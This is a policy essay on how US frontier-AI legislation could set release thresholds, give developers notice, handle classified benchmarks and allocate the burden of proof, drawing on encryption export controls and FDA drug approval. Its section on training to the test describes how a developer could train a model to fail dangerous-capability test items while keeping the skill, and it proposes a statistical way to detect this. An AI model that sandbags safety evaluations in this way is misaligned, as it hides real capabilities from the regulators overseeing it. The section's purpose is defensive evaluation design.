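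The FAA can enforce its conditions because it can withhold the certificate. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would give the regulator a comparable decision to which it could attach conditions. The July FRONTIER text has no such step, so its agency could set conditions this way only if Congress required notice before release and authorized the agency to impose them. Under the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, Commerce would write general regulations, and deployment would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations for each model. Those recommendations could address an unforeseen ability quickly, but the next developer would learn nothing from them unless a finding was published.

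### Keeping thresholds current

Regular review is the simplest way to keep a threshold from becoming outdated. The July FRONTIER text requires the under secretary to review the rules for safety plans every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. A small agency could manage a review about once a year at most, but a review can end with no change, and an overworked agency will often choose that outcome. It would be better to require the agency to publish its latest test results next to the existing threshold and explain why the threshold should stay.

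The under secretary may only raise the coverage thresholds. Yet the bill also requires the under secretary to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency, which let smaller training runs produce dangerous abilities. Rep. Trahan's office describes the power as "calibrated to reach" risky developers, but raising a threshold can only release developers from duties. The restriction stops the agency from expanding its own reach, which some sponsors probably wanted. But if a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, the agency would need Congress to lower the threshold, whereas the European Commission can amend its compute figure itself.

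Expert panels can notice a new danger sooner than a scheduled review. The July text provides for them, but only to advise on granting and revoking IVO licences. The statute could also let these panels propose a new threshold and require the agency to answer publicly within, say, 60 days, which would add little burden. The agency should keep the final decision, since many of the best-informed experts work for the companies or have investments in them.

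When waiting for comments would be dangerous, an agency can issue an interim rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November Commerce used an interim rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Export control law exempts Commerce from the usual comment procedure. An agency bound by section 553 would have to show good cause for skipping it, and courts interpret that exception narrowly.

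Congress could instead grant a specific interim power with a time limit. The workplace safety law, for example, allows emergency standards for up to six months when workers face "grave danger". But the Supreme Court blocked the best-known recent use of that power, a 2021 vaccine-or-test rule for about 84 million workers, because it thought the rule went beyond workplace hazards. An interim rule that halted all new releases would be open to a similar objection, but one that only added a hacking task to a published list should not be.

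An expiry date puts pressure on Congress instead of the agency. In the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act, the transparency and audit requirements and the freeze on state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress would have to reconsider the law, but companies that dislike the requirements could escape them by blocking a vote. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed at the end of September 2025 despite support in both parties, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. An expiry date makes more sense for an individual threshold, which the agency could replace, than for the agency's powers.

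### Models already in training

A developer may start training a model under one threshold and finish under another. American law does not generally treat applying the new threshold to that model as retroactive punishment. An agency needs express permission from Congress to attach new penalties to past conduct, but it can apply a rule about releases to any model not yet released, even if the developer has already spent a billion dollars on it.

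The July FRONTIER text provides a transition period only when the coverage thresholds change. A new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to duties that arise after that. Since these thresholds can only rise, the delay postpones relief for developers. New minimum requirements for safety plans, which could add to developers' work, could take effect after the usual 30 days. The sponsors may have meant to protect developers from surprises, but if so, the longer delay should apply to these requirements instead.

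Ball proposes a grace period for his disclosure duties. If a developer is covered on the day of enactment and plans to launch a model within the next 180 days, it would have 120 days from launch to comply. Such a developer already has 180 days from enactment to publish its safety plan, so the grace period extends that deadline only if the model launches more than 60 days after enactment. A grace period suits a duty to publish a document, because the document is nearly as useful four months late. If it applied to a limit on dangerous capability, the developer could sell the model for four months before anyone had to show that it met the limit.

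The aviation approach would give developers more certainty. A developer could notify the agency when it commits to a training run and receive a written list of the thresholds and test protocols that will apply. The list might stay valid for 12 months, since five years would cover several generations of models. New duties on security and containment could apply to everyone sooner, because a developer can usually meet them without retraining the model. If the agency discovered a serious danger, it could depart from the list by issuing a special condition and giving its reasons.

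Developers would have an incentive to file early, perhaps for models they had barely planned, to keep an older and easier threshold. Requiring them to describe the planned run, including its approximate compute and starting date, would make this harder. The list should also lapse for later versions of the model. Aircraft makers have kept old designs in production for decades by certifying changes to them, partly under older rules. The 737 MAX, for example, descends from an aircraft certified in 1967. An AI company could do much the same by repeatedly retraining one base model, so each substantial update would need to meet the thresholds in force when the developer began work on it.

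## How developers learn the standard before they build

Developers have notice when they can find out what the law requires in time to act on it. With a written list of thresholds at the start of a training run, one developer would learn the rules for one model. Developers need some of this information earlier, when they decide what to build.

An agency could publish a release standard's criteria, pass mark, test method and test items. The table uses a rule on hacking ability as an example.

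| | Example | What a developer gains | What publication gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criteria** | Taking over a defended company network without a person directing each step | Knows which ability matters | Very little |
| **Pass mark** | Success in half of all attempts | Knows how much ability is too much | How much attacking ability officials will tolerate |
| **Test method** | 200 runs of 100 million tokens each, with safeguards off | Can run a similar test itself | Some clues about how to hide an ability |
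| **Test items** | The simulated network and its flaws | Can rehearse the exact test | The answers, and perhaps flaws that exist in real systems |

People who argue about secrecy often treat test items and criteria alike. Executive Order 14409, for instance, classifies the whole benchmarking process, though some of the reasons for hiding test items do not apply to the criteria.

### What a developer must know at each stage

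At the design stage, a company chooses the model's size, its training data and how it will sell the model. Some of these choices are hard to reverse. For example, a developer that wants to stay below a biological threshold can leave detailed virology papers out of the training data, but only before training, so it needs to know the criteria and pass mark while it is still designing the model. A company that plans to publish its weights also needs to know whether the standard is stricter for published weights than for hosted access, since its whole business may depend on the answer.

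During training, developers can test saved copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. If the agency has published its test method, their results should roughly match the official ones. A developer that sees hacking ability rising towards the threshold can change the remaining training or start building safeguards. Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask about models still under development. But according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), companies were told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. If so, a company gets the official answer after it has spent most of the money.

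Before final testing, the developer needs to know the safeguard standard and the rules for handling the model during review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the federal framework would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Nolan adds that the framework would limit access by the company's own employees. A company whose engineers already write code with the new model would have to plan for losing access to it for up to 30 days.

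Finally, a developer needs a date by which the agency must answer. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30-day wait. If a model leads its market for six months, that wait uses up a sixth of the time.

Early notice could save developers money. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the developer sees a one-in-five chance that the finished model will exceed a limit the regulator hasn't announced. Its expected loss is $200 million. If it knew the limit, it might spend $50 million on filtering data and testing checkpoints, and cut the chance to one in twenty. Its expected cost, including that spending, would then be $100 million. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because a developer can often retrain a refused model or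 sell it to fewer customers.

Even when developers know exactly where the threshold is, they still run some risk of training a model that unexpectedly crosses it. They can forecast a model's average error fairly well from its size and training data, but they are much worse at forecasting particular skills.

### The argument for publishing the criteria

The Atlantic Council argues for publishing the standard because "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around." This argument depends on several premises, some more secure than others.

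The case for advance notice assumes that developers commit their money before the regulator decides. This is true of a model's raw ability, which depends mostly on the training run, but less true of safeguards, because a developer can add a filter or limit which customers get access in the last weeks before launch. Late notice of a safeguard standard is therefore less of a problem for developers than late notice of a capability threshold.

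This approach also assumes that developers who know the standard will build differently. They have a financial reason to, and software companies changed their products when the US government limited the encryption they could export.

The events of August are good evidence that briefing companies privately is not an adequate substitute for publishing the standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), while companies that officials did not invite to the later briefing remained uninformed. Semafor, a news site, noted that unbriefed companies could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in.

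Even the companies at the briefing may not have learned enough about the standard. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined those capabilities or risks. Developers of open-weight models did not know whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models.

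Publication also lets outsiders check whether officials apply the standard consistently. The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists warns in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the agency is equipped to catch its errors. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*), but nearly all of the 132 pages the government produced were blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

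The most disputed premise is that officials can publish the criteria without helping attackers. De Mooy and the Atlantic Council accept that some technical detail should stay classified. De Mooy wants the government to publish the categories of capability that lead to review, the standard of evidence, and the process the NSA director uses to decide. An attacker could not learn how to break into anything from these. The order does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which expresses a preference without giving a security reason.

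### Training to the test

Developers who know the test can prepare for it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, at Stanford and other universities, describe a trade-off between public and private benchmarks. Public benchmarks let people compare results and work towards common goals, but models trained on the questions get inflated scores. Private benchmarks avoid this problem, but outsiders have less reason to trust them.

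A developer wants its model to score low on a test for dangerous abilities, which reverses the usual incentive. If it had the test items, it could train the model to fail those tasks without removing the underlying skill. If it had the items from a safeguard test, it could train its filter to block the listed attacks but leave it weak against others.

Volkswagen did something similar with a published emissions test. Regulators had announced the limit and the laboratory driving cycle, and the company wrote software that recognised the cycle and ran the full emission controls only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars had the software by the time American regulators exposed it in 2015. The EU later added road tests, in which traffic and driving conditions vary, but it continued to publish the limits.

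An AI agency could publish its criteria and pass mark but keep the test items secret, as examiners do with a driving theory test. It could also release practice items of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 practice items and 60 of 100 secret ones. The standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a 40-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The agency would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained the model to fail the practice items.

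The agency must keep writing new secret tasks, because a developer that hosts the model during the test could record the ones it uses. It must also show that the secret tasks are no harder than the practice tasks, perhaps by having outside experts with security clearance compare them. It could publish secret tasks once they are no longer in use, so that developers and researchers can check past decisions.

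### Building just below the line

A published pass mark also lets developers aim just below it. If a rule restricts models that succeed in half their attempts, a company may stop at 48%. In one sense the rule has worked, since the company has limited a dangerous ability to a level the agency accepts. If 48% is still too dangerous, the agency should lower the pass mark.

The problem is more serious when the threshold measures a proxy such as compute because, as De Mooy points out, developers can arrange their training to stay under it. A company could then avoid the rule without making its model any safer. Publishing a capability criterion alongside the compute threshold helps, because developers then know that the agency may examine even a small model if it has a listed capability.

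Stepped duties also give developers less reason to stop just short of a threshold. A model that scores 48% could need nearly the same security and monitoring as one that scores 52%, with the strictest limits on release applying only to the higher-scoring model.

### The best defence of classified benchmarks

The security argument for secrecy is stronger for cyber tests than for most others, because a realistic test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but acknowledges that classifying such a test prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. *Benchmaxxing*, by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, adds that attackers may treat whatever a public benchmark leaves out as a weak point. Detailed benchmarks could also help malicious groups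 improve their own AI systems, according to *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026).

A column in Semafor defends the framework on different grounds, arguing that the science is too immature for the government to have a real safety standard to hide, and that the review is mainly useful for giving officials a head start on new capabilities. A government would want to keep information about offensive and defensive cyber abilities private anyway. The IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also welcomed the classified benchmarks as one of several steps towards a more systematic approach.

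These points make a good case for a secret intelligence assessment that companies join voluntarily, but a weaker one for a law that can keep a product off the market. Officials can use an assessment to warn the government about new capabilities without also using it to decide on a release. If the science is too immature for a published standard, it is also a weak basis for refusing a developer permission.

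The security argument for secrecy applies to most test items, parts of the method, and possibly some pass marks. For example, publishing a limit on a model's ability to attack electricity networks could reveal how strong officials think the networks' defences are. In such cases, the agency could publish a lower screening line and keep the real limit classified. Any model below the public line could go ahead, and the developer of a model above it would have to ask the agency. De Mooy proposes a similar system, with a public compute or capability screen followed by classified attack tests. Developers would lose some certainty, but they would know how to design a model that avoids the secret test.

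### Encryption export controls

The US export controls on encryption that De Mooy cites as a precedent go back more than thirty years. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many.

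The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it had reason to oppose the spread of encryption it could not break. Until 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption software as a munition, under the same list as tanks and missiles. The line for ordinary commercial products then moved in several steps:

| Date | Public rule for ordinary commercial products |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick approval for mass-market software using certain ciphers with keys up to 40 bits |
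| December 1996 | Commerce takes over; keys up to 56 bits allowed if the company commits to building a way for authorities to recover them |
| December 1998 | 56-bit keys allowed without that commitment, after one technical review |
| January 2000 | Any key length for most products and customers, after one technical review |
| June 2010 | Companies classify most products themselves |

Companies designed products to meet the export limit on encryption. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At roughly 90 billion keys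 a second, that machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

The rules therefore lagged behind the technology, even though the limit was public. But publishing the limit let outsiders demonstrate that the permitted products were weak, and let companies argue for a specific change. The old limit was still creating security risks in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using leftover export-grade encryption, fifteen years after most companies had stopped needing it. An AI rule could do similar damage if it pushed developers to weaken an ability that defenders also need.

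Under today's rules, a company first checks whether its product uses encryption above published technical limits, such as 56 bits for ciphers that use the same key at both ends. If it does, the company checks the product against a list of sensitive types. It can classify most unlisted products itself and export them to most destinations at once, though some require a yearly report. For a listed product, it must send Commerce a formal classification request with technical details, and a copy goes to the NSA. Thirty days after submitting a complete request, it may generally export the product to most destinations, even without a reply. Some products and government customers still require a licence.

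The NSA can thus take part in the review without keeping the rule secret. A release statute could use the same three groups: models that developers classify themselves, models that need a request with a deadline, and a few that need permission. The deadline protects developers from agency delays, and self-classification gives officials time to examine the difficult cases. Self-classification relies on companies being honest, so the agency would need to audit some of their classifications.

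De Mooy's phrase "bit-length equivalent for AI" is an imperfect comparison because developers can't set a model's exact hacking ability the way engineers choose a key length. Training compute is the closest equivalent. In January 2025, Commerce announced export controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but in May, before companies had to comply, it said it would rescind them. Developers could easily predict whether a model would cross that line, but it had the usual defects of a compute threshold.

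Another part of the encryption rules may be more useful. The list of sensitive types includes products with "penetration capabilities" that can attack or disrupt networks, but it sets no numerical threshold for those capabilities. A company unsure whether its product is covered can file a request and get an answer. An AI agency could combine a similar public description with worked examples and a deadline until it knows enough to set a pass mark.

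### Bernstein v. Department of Justice

The encryption rules also produced the best-known American case on whether the government can license computer code. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had invented. He wanted to share a paper about it and the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1993 the department told him he needed a licence for everything he had submitted. After he sued in 1995, it said he did not need one for the paper.

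Bernstein argued that the rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints, because a censor can suppress speech before anyone has judged whether it does harm. The government answered that it was controlling what the code could do, not the ideas in it.

In May 1999 a federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. It also found the procedure inadequate. Officials normally had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but a referral had no time limit. The internal appeal had no firm deadline,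 and the rules did not allow a court to review the final decision.

The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a way to control a computer and that exporting it was conduct. The majority ruled only on source code, not on object code, which computers execute directly.

The ruling never became lasting precedent because the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel. Commerce then relaxed its rules in January 2000. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the disputed provisions against Bernstein. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but it did not decide whether the new rules were valid.

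### What the Constitution asks of a licensing law

Due process requires the government to give fair notice before it punishes someone. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the FCC had tightened its indecency policy after the broadcasts. Courts tolerate vaguer rules for businesses, which can take legal advice or ask the agency what a rule means. An AI developer that faced a fine under a secret pass mark would still have a strong objection unless officials had told it the mark in time.

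The law is less clear when an agency refuses permission without imposing a penalty. In *Satellite Broadcasting v. FCC* (1987), a federal appeals court applied the fair-notice principle after the agency had dismissed a company's licence application under an unclear filing rule. A developer could cite that case, though a court might defer more to the government when national security is at stake.

A federal statute also requires agencies to publish their general substantive rules in the Federal Register. If an agency doesn't publish such a rule, it cannot use it against someone who lacked actual and timely notice of it. This would help a small developer more than a company that had learned of the rule at a private briefing. The government might argue that a classified benchmark is exempt from disclosure, so a new statute should specify whether the agency may base a refusal on one.

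The requirements are stricter if the law requires a license for speech. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court required "narrow, objective, and definite standards" to guide officials who issue permits for marches. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down a film censorship scheme and held that a censor may hold back a film only briefly before going to court and must prove that the film is unprotected, and that the court must decide promptly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that permits that do not depend on content, such as those for large events in a park, do not require the full *Freedman* procedure, but officials still need adequate standards.

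If a court treated model releases like films, the MONITOR Act's approval rule would need short deadlines and quick access to a judge. The two 90-day appeals in S. 5616 would be hard to defend. The export power that Commerce used in June would also be open to attack, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual statutory judicial review. Constitutional claims remain possible, however.

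### Are model weights and outputs speech?

No Supreme Court decision settles whether releasing an AI model is speech. The argument that it is speech is strongest for published weights, which researchers share so that others can study and change a model, much as cryptographers share source code. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech. A model's outputs are mostly words or images, and people have a right to receive information as well as to send it. Developers can also argue that they make editorial choices when they train a model to answer in a particular way.

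One argument against treating model weights as speech is that no person writes or reads the billions of numbers in them. In this they resemble object code, which the Bernstein majority did not rule on. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the program did. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's words were speech. When an AI agent logs into someone else's server, its action would not be protected if a person did it.

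Corley is probably the best guide to what most courts would do. Under it, weights and outputs would get some protection, but the government could still regulate dangerous functions if it did not restrict much more than necessary. A rule about breaking into networks would be safer from legal challenge than one about what a model may say on chemistry, because the chemistry rule depends on content. A court could easily draw the line elsewhere, though.

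Published weights have the strongest claim to be speech, but a check before release also matters most for them, because nobody can recall them. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a judge blocked a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. The case suggests that courts may allow a restraint when the danger is grave enough, but it also shows that the reason for a restraint can disappear within months.

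A careful statute would include definite criteria, a short deadline and prompt court review even if the First Amendment turns out not to require them. Developers need the criteria and the deadline to plan. The main drawback is that officials would sometimes have to go to court before they had finished studying a model.

### Answers for a single case

Published criteria will leave doubtful cases, such as whether a particular test network counts as "defended". An advisory opinion lets a developer describe its facts and ask how the law applies. Existing agencies use several versions:

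| Tool | Time | Who can rely on it | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter ruling on tax | Usually several months | The taxpayer who asked | Yes, with names removed |
| Federal Election Commission advisory opinion | 60 days in most cases | The person who asked and anyone whose situation is the same in all material respects | Yes |
| Customs ruling on the tariff for a product | Often about 30 days | The importer who asked | Yes, in a searchable database |
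| Encryption classification | Up to 30 days before most exports may begin | The exporter | Generally no |

The election version suits AI best because it gives a rival with the same question the same protection. But its deadline doesn't help when the agency can't act. The election commission needs four votes to issue an opinion, and it had too few members for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020. An AI statute should say what happens when the agency fails to answer. If the question is about coverage, the statute could let the developer rely on its own reasonable reading until the agency replies, but that would be too lenient for a question about a serious danger.

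Early meetings, like those between drug companies and their regulator, suit problems that a developer can't yet state precisely. A team might show officials its training plan and learn that the officials expect a test it hadn't considered. Spoken advice is hard to prove later, so both sides should sign a written record of which answers bind the agency. Companies with large Washington offices will get more meetings unless the agency must offer them to every covered developer.

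Developers may hesitate to consult the regulator if a question can start an enforcement case. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to restrictions, and concludes that review thresholds should not depend on what companies volunteer. The statute could bar the agency from penalising a developer merely for what it reveals in an honest request, while still letting officials act on an imminent danger. It should also require every developer to report the same basic facts, so that a company gains nothing by avoiding the agency.

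Published decisions help developers who didn't request them. Customs must publish its rulings within 90 days, so importers can search more than 200,000 of them. It generally must also take public comments before reversing a ruling that has been in effect for at least 60 days, which gives importers some warning. An AI agency would have far fewer cases. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, removing a company's name from a decision would seldom hide its identity. Publishing a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could also help attackers.

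The agency could immediately publish a short decision with the criterion, the result and the main reason, then add the technical evidence after the developer has fixed the weakness. De Mooy would classify specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

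## How the agency decides on approval, conditions or refusal

The agency needs a decision rule that defines what must be shown about a model, who must show it, how certain the proof must be, and what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Two laws with the same threshold and the same test can produce opposite outcomes for the same model if they differ on just one of these elements.

### Who has to prove it

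Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to supply evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer has the model, the training records and the engineers, so it can supply most of the evidence far more easily than officials can, but that does not mean it should lose every close case.

Maloy argued for the SAFE AI Act by saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Her argument is about requiring companies to produce evidence, and it leaves open who loses if that evidence is ambiguous. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, goes further in a framework she has not yet turned into a bill. Developers of high-risk systems would have to demonstrate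 safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Other proposals make the government prove its case. Under the July text of the FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer can ask for a hearing on a provisional order, where the Commerce Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define "adequate", and the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. If the developer sues over a final order, the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so the developer has the harder task in court.

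Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an essay on a national security site, wants the burden to stay with the government throughout, so that no restriction would last without an independently validated finding and a written decision. The draft bill linked to Anthropic would apparently require even more of officials. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to halt a model, and no agency could suspend one by itself, according to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian agency's second-hand summary of reports by Reuters and Politico. The company has promised to revise the bill.

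The debate has quickly moved past whether the government should have such a power. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish risk plans before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By 30 November 2026 he also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In the Senate talks Stan described in September, the negotiators would let a company challenge a block in federal court, but they had not agreed how much power the government should have.

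### One model under two rules

The law restricts any model whose true success rate at a listed network attack is at least 50% with its safeguards removed. In a hypothetical test, a model called Heron succeeds in 92 of 200 runs, or 46%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 53%, so the test does not establish whether Heron's true rate reaches the threshold.

Suppose the law requires approval before release, as the MONITOR Act does, and the developer must show with 95% confidence that its model is below the line. Heron stays off the market because its confidence interval includes 50%. If developers could instead release a model unless the agency showed with the same confidence that it was above the line, Heron would go on sale because of that same interval.

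The 95% standard is an assumption. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service, and public summaries of the bill give no standard of proof. If officials had no prior view of Heron's success rate, the 92 successes would leave about a 13% chance that the true rate is 50% or higher. Both rules would therefore release Heron if the law required proof only on the balance of probabilities. Who carries the burden of proof matters most when the law demands a high degree of certainty.

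The actual FRONTIER text would be harder for the government to use than this example suggests. The Secretary would have to connect Heron's score to an imminent catastrophic risk, and neither 46% nor 60% on a simulated network would establish that connection. The developer could launch on the day it published a report on Heron's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, the contents listed in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* concluded that the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events".

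More testing would probably settle Heron's case. If its true rate is 46%, about 1,200 runs would give an 80% chance of putting the whole interval below 50%. At the token price assumed earlier, those runs would cost $600,000. If the agency can order extra runs and the deadline leaves time for them, it doesn't have to guess.

### How certain the proof should be

Officials can choose a standard of proof by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model is over the line, *B* the benefit that people lose if the agency withholds a safe model, and *H* the expected harm if it releases a dangerous one. Release is the better choice when

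*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose withholding a safe model for a few months costs $300 million. If the developer only hosts the model, it can correct a mistake quickly, so suppose releasing a dangerous model costs $1 billion. The agency should then allow release whenever the probability of danger is below 23%. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can correct the mistake, and releasing a dangerous model might cost $10 billion. The limit then falls to about 3%. Heron, with a 13% probability of danger, would qualify for hosted access but not for published weights.

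These figures are guesses, as any figures used in FRONTIER's test of benefits against risks would be. An agency should not make new estimates for every model. It could make them once for each kind of release, take public comments, and use the results to set a fixed standard. Even rough figures show why "more likely than not" is a poor standard for published weights.

### How the United States approves drugs

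Rasser recalls that in May the White House adviser Kevin Hassett compared a possible security review for AI models to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. The comparison is useful partly because Congress has tried both allowing new drugs to be sold unless the FDA objects and banning their sale until it approves them. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days if the agency had not objected.

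In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time Merrell answered, the 60-day review period started again. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, and Congress changed the law that year to require FDA approval before any new drug could be sold.

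Kelsey was right, but under the old default she could hold the drug back only by finding gaps in the paperwork. A law that releases products automatically should let a worried reviewer openly ask for more time.

The 1962 law also required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA long expected two convincing trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. The company must show that the drug is both safe and effective.

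The FDA still uses the older default when a company wants to begin testing a drug on people. The company sends in its plan and may start after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Trials involve few people under close supervision, so a mistake does less damage than it would after a drug goes on sale.

Companies can meet FDA staff to discuss the design of their main trials. They can also ask for a special protocol assessment, which the agency aims to answer within 45 days. If the company and the FDA agree on the design in writing, the FDA cannot change the agreement after the trial starts unless the company consents or a substantial new scientific issue about safety or effectiveness emerges. The company then knows what kind of evidence it needs before it pays for the trial.

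After the company applies for approval, the FDA has 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months of that check and 90% of priority ones within six. That is about 12 and eight months after submission. In 2025 the FDA also began a pilot scheme that aims to decide on a few drugs of national priority in one to two months.

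Of the 50 novel drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024, 37 (74%) passed on their first review. That share overstates a new applicant's chances because it excludes drugs that the agency turned down and has not yet approved. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (2014) followed 302 applications from 2000 to 2012. The agency approved half on the first attempt and nearly three-quarters eventually. For drugs that needed more than one attempt, the median delay was 435 days.

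When the FDA turns down a drug application, it sends a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies and, where possible, what would fix them. It generally kept these letters secret for decades, until it began publishing them in 2025. *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs* (Lurie et al., 2015) compared 61 letters with what the companies told the public, and found that the companies' press releases covered only 14% of the points in the letters. An AI agency should itself publish the main reasons for a refusal, since a developer has little reason to describe its own model's faults accurately.

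Approval can come with conditions. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, but restricted it to registered prescribers and pharmacies and required pregnancy tests for patients who could conceive. The agency can also approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence and require another trial afterwards. If that trial fails, withdrawing approval can take years. The follow-up trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed in 2019, but the drug kept its approval until 2023.

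A company that disagrees with a refusal can appeal to more senior FDA officials, ask for a formal hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. Most companies instead fix the problem and apply again.

### What carries over to AI

A drug's label names a disease, a dose and a group of patients, so a trial can test the drug for exactly that use. A general model has no use defined that narrowly. FRONTIER's transparency report would state a model's intended uses, but regulators worry about the unintended ones.

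A drug has a fixed composition, and its maker needs permission for important changes. A developer may adjust a hosted model's filters every week, and customers connect the model to tools that the testers never saw. Drug trials recruit patients who resemble the drug's future users, but researchers testing a model cannot recruit a representative sample of criminals. People who take risky drugs are also protected by a doctor's advice and their own consent. The victims of a cyberattack have no similar protection, since they may never have used the model.

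Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power, and Ezell raised several of these problems in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum amount of experimentation and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. They think this fits frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, several companies share the work of building and deploying it, and its risks can spread from one system or user to others. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms, either. They object to copying drug approval in a simple form, but they expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of the obstacles.

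The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more favourable in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended that developers have to prove their models are safe and that regulators keep examining models from development through to use. Repeated checks partly answer the objection that a model keeps changing, but they do less to address the lack of a trial population, and they need more staff than a single review.

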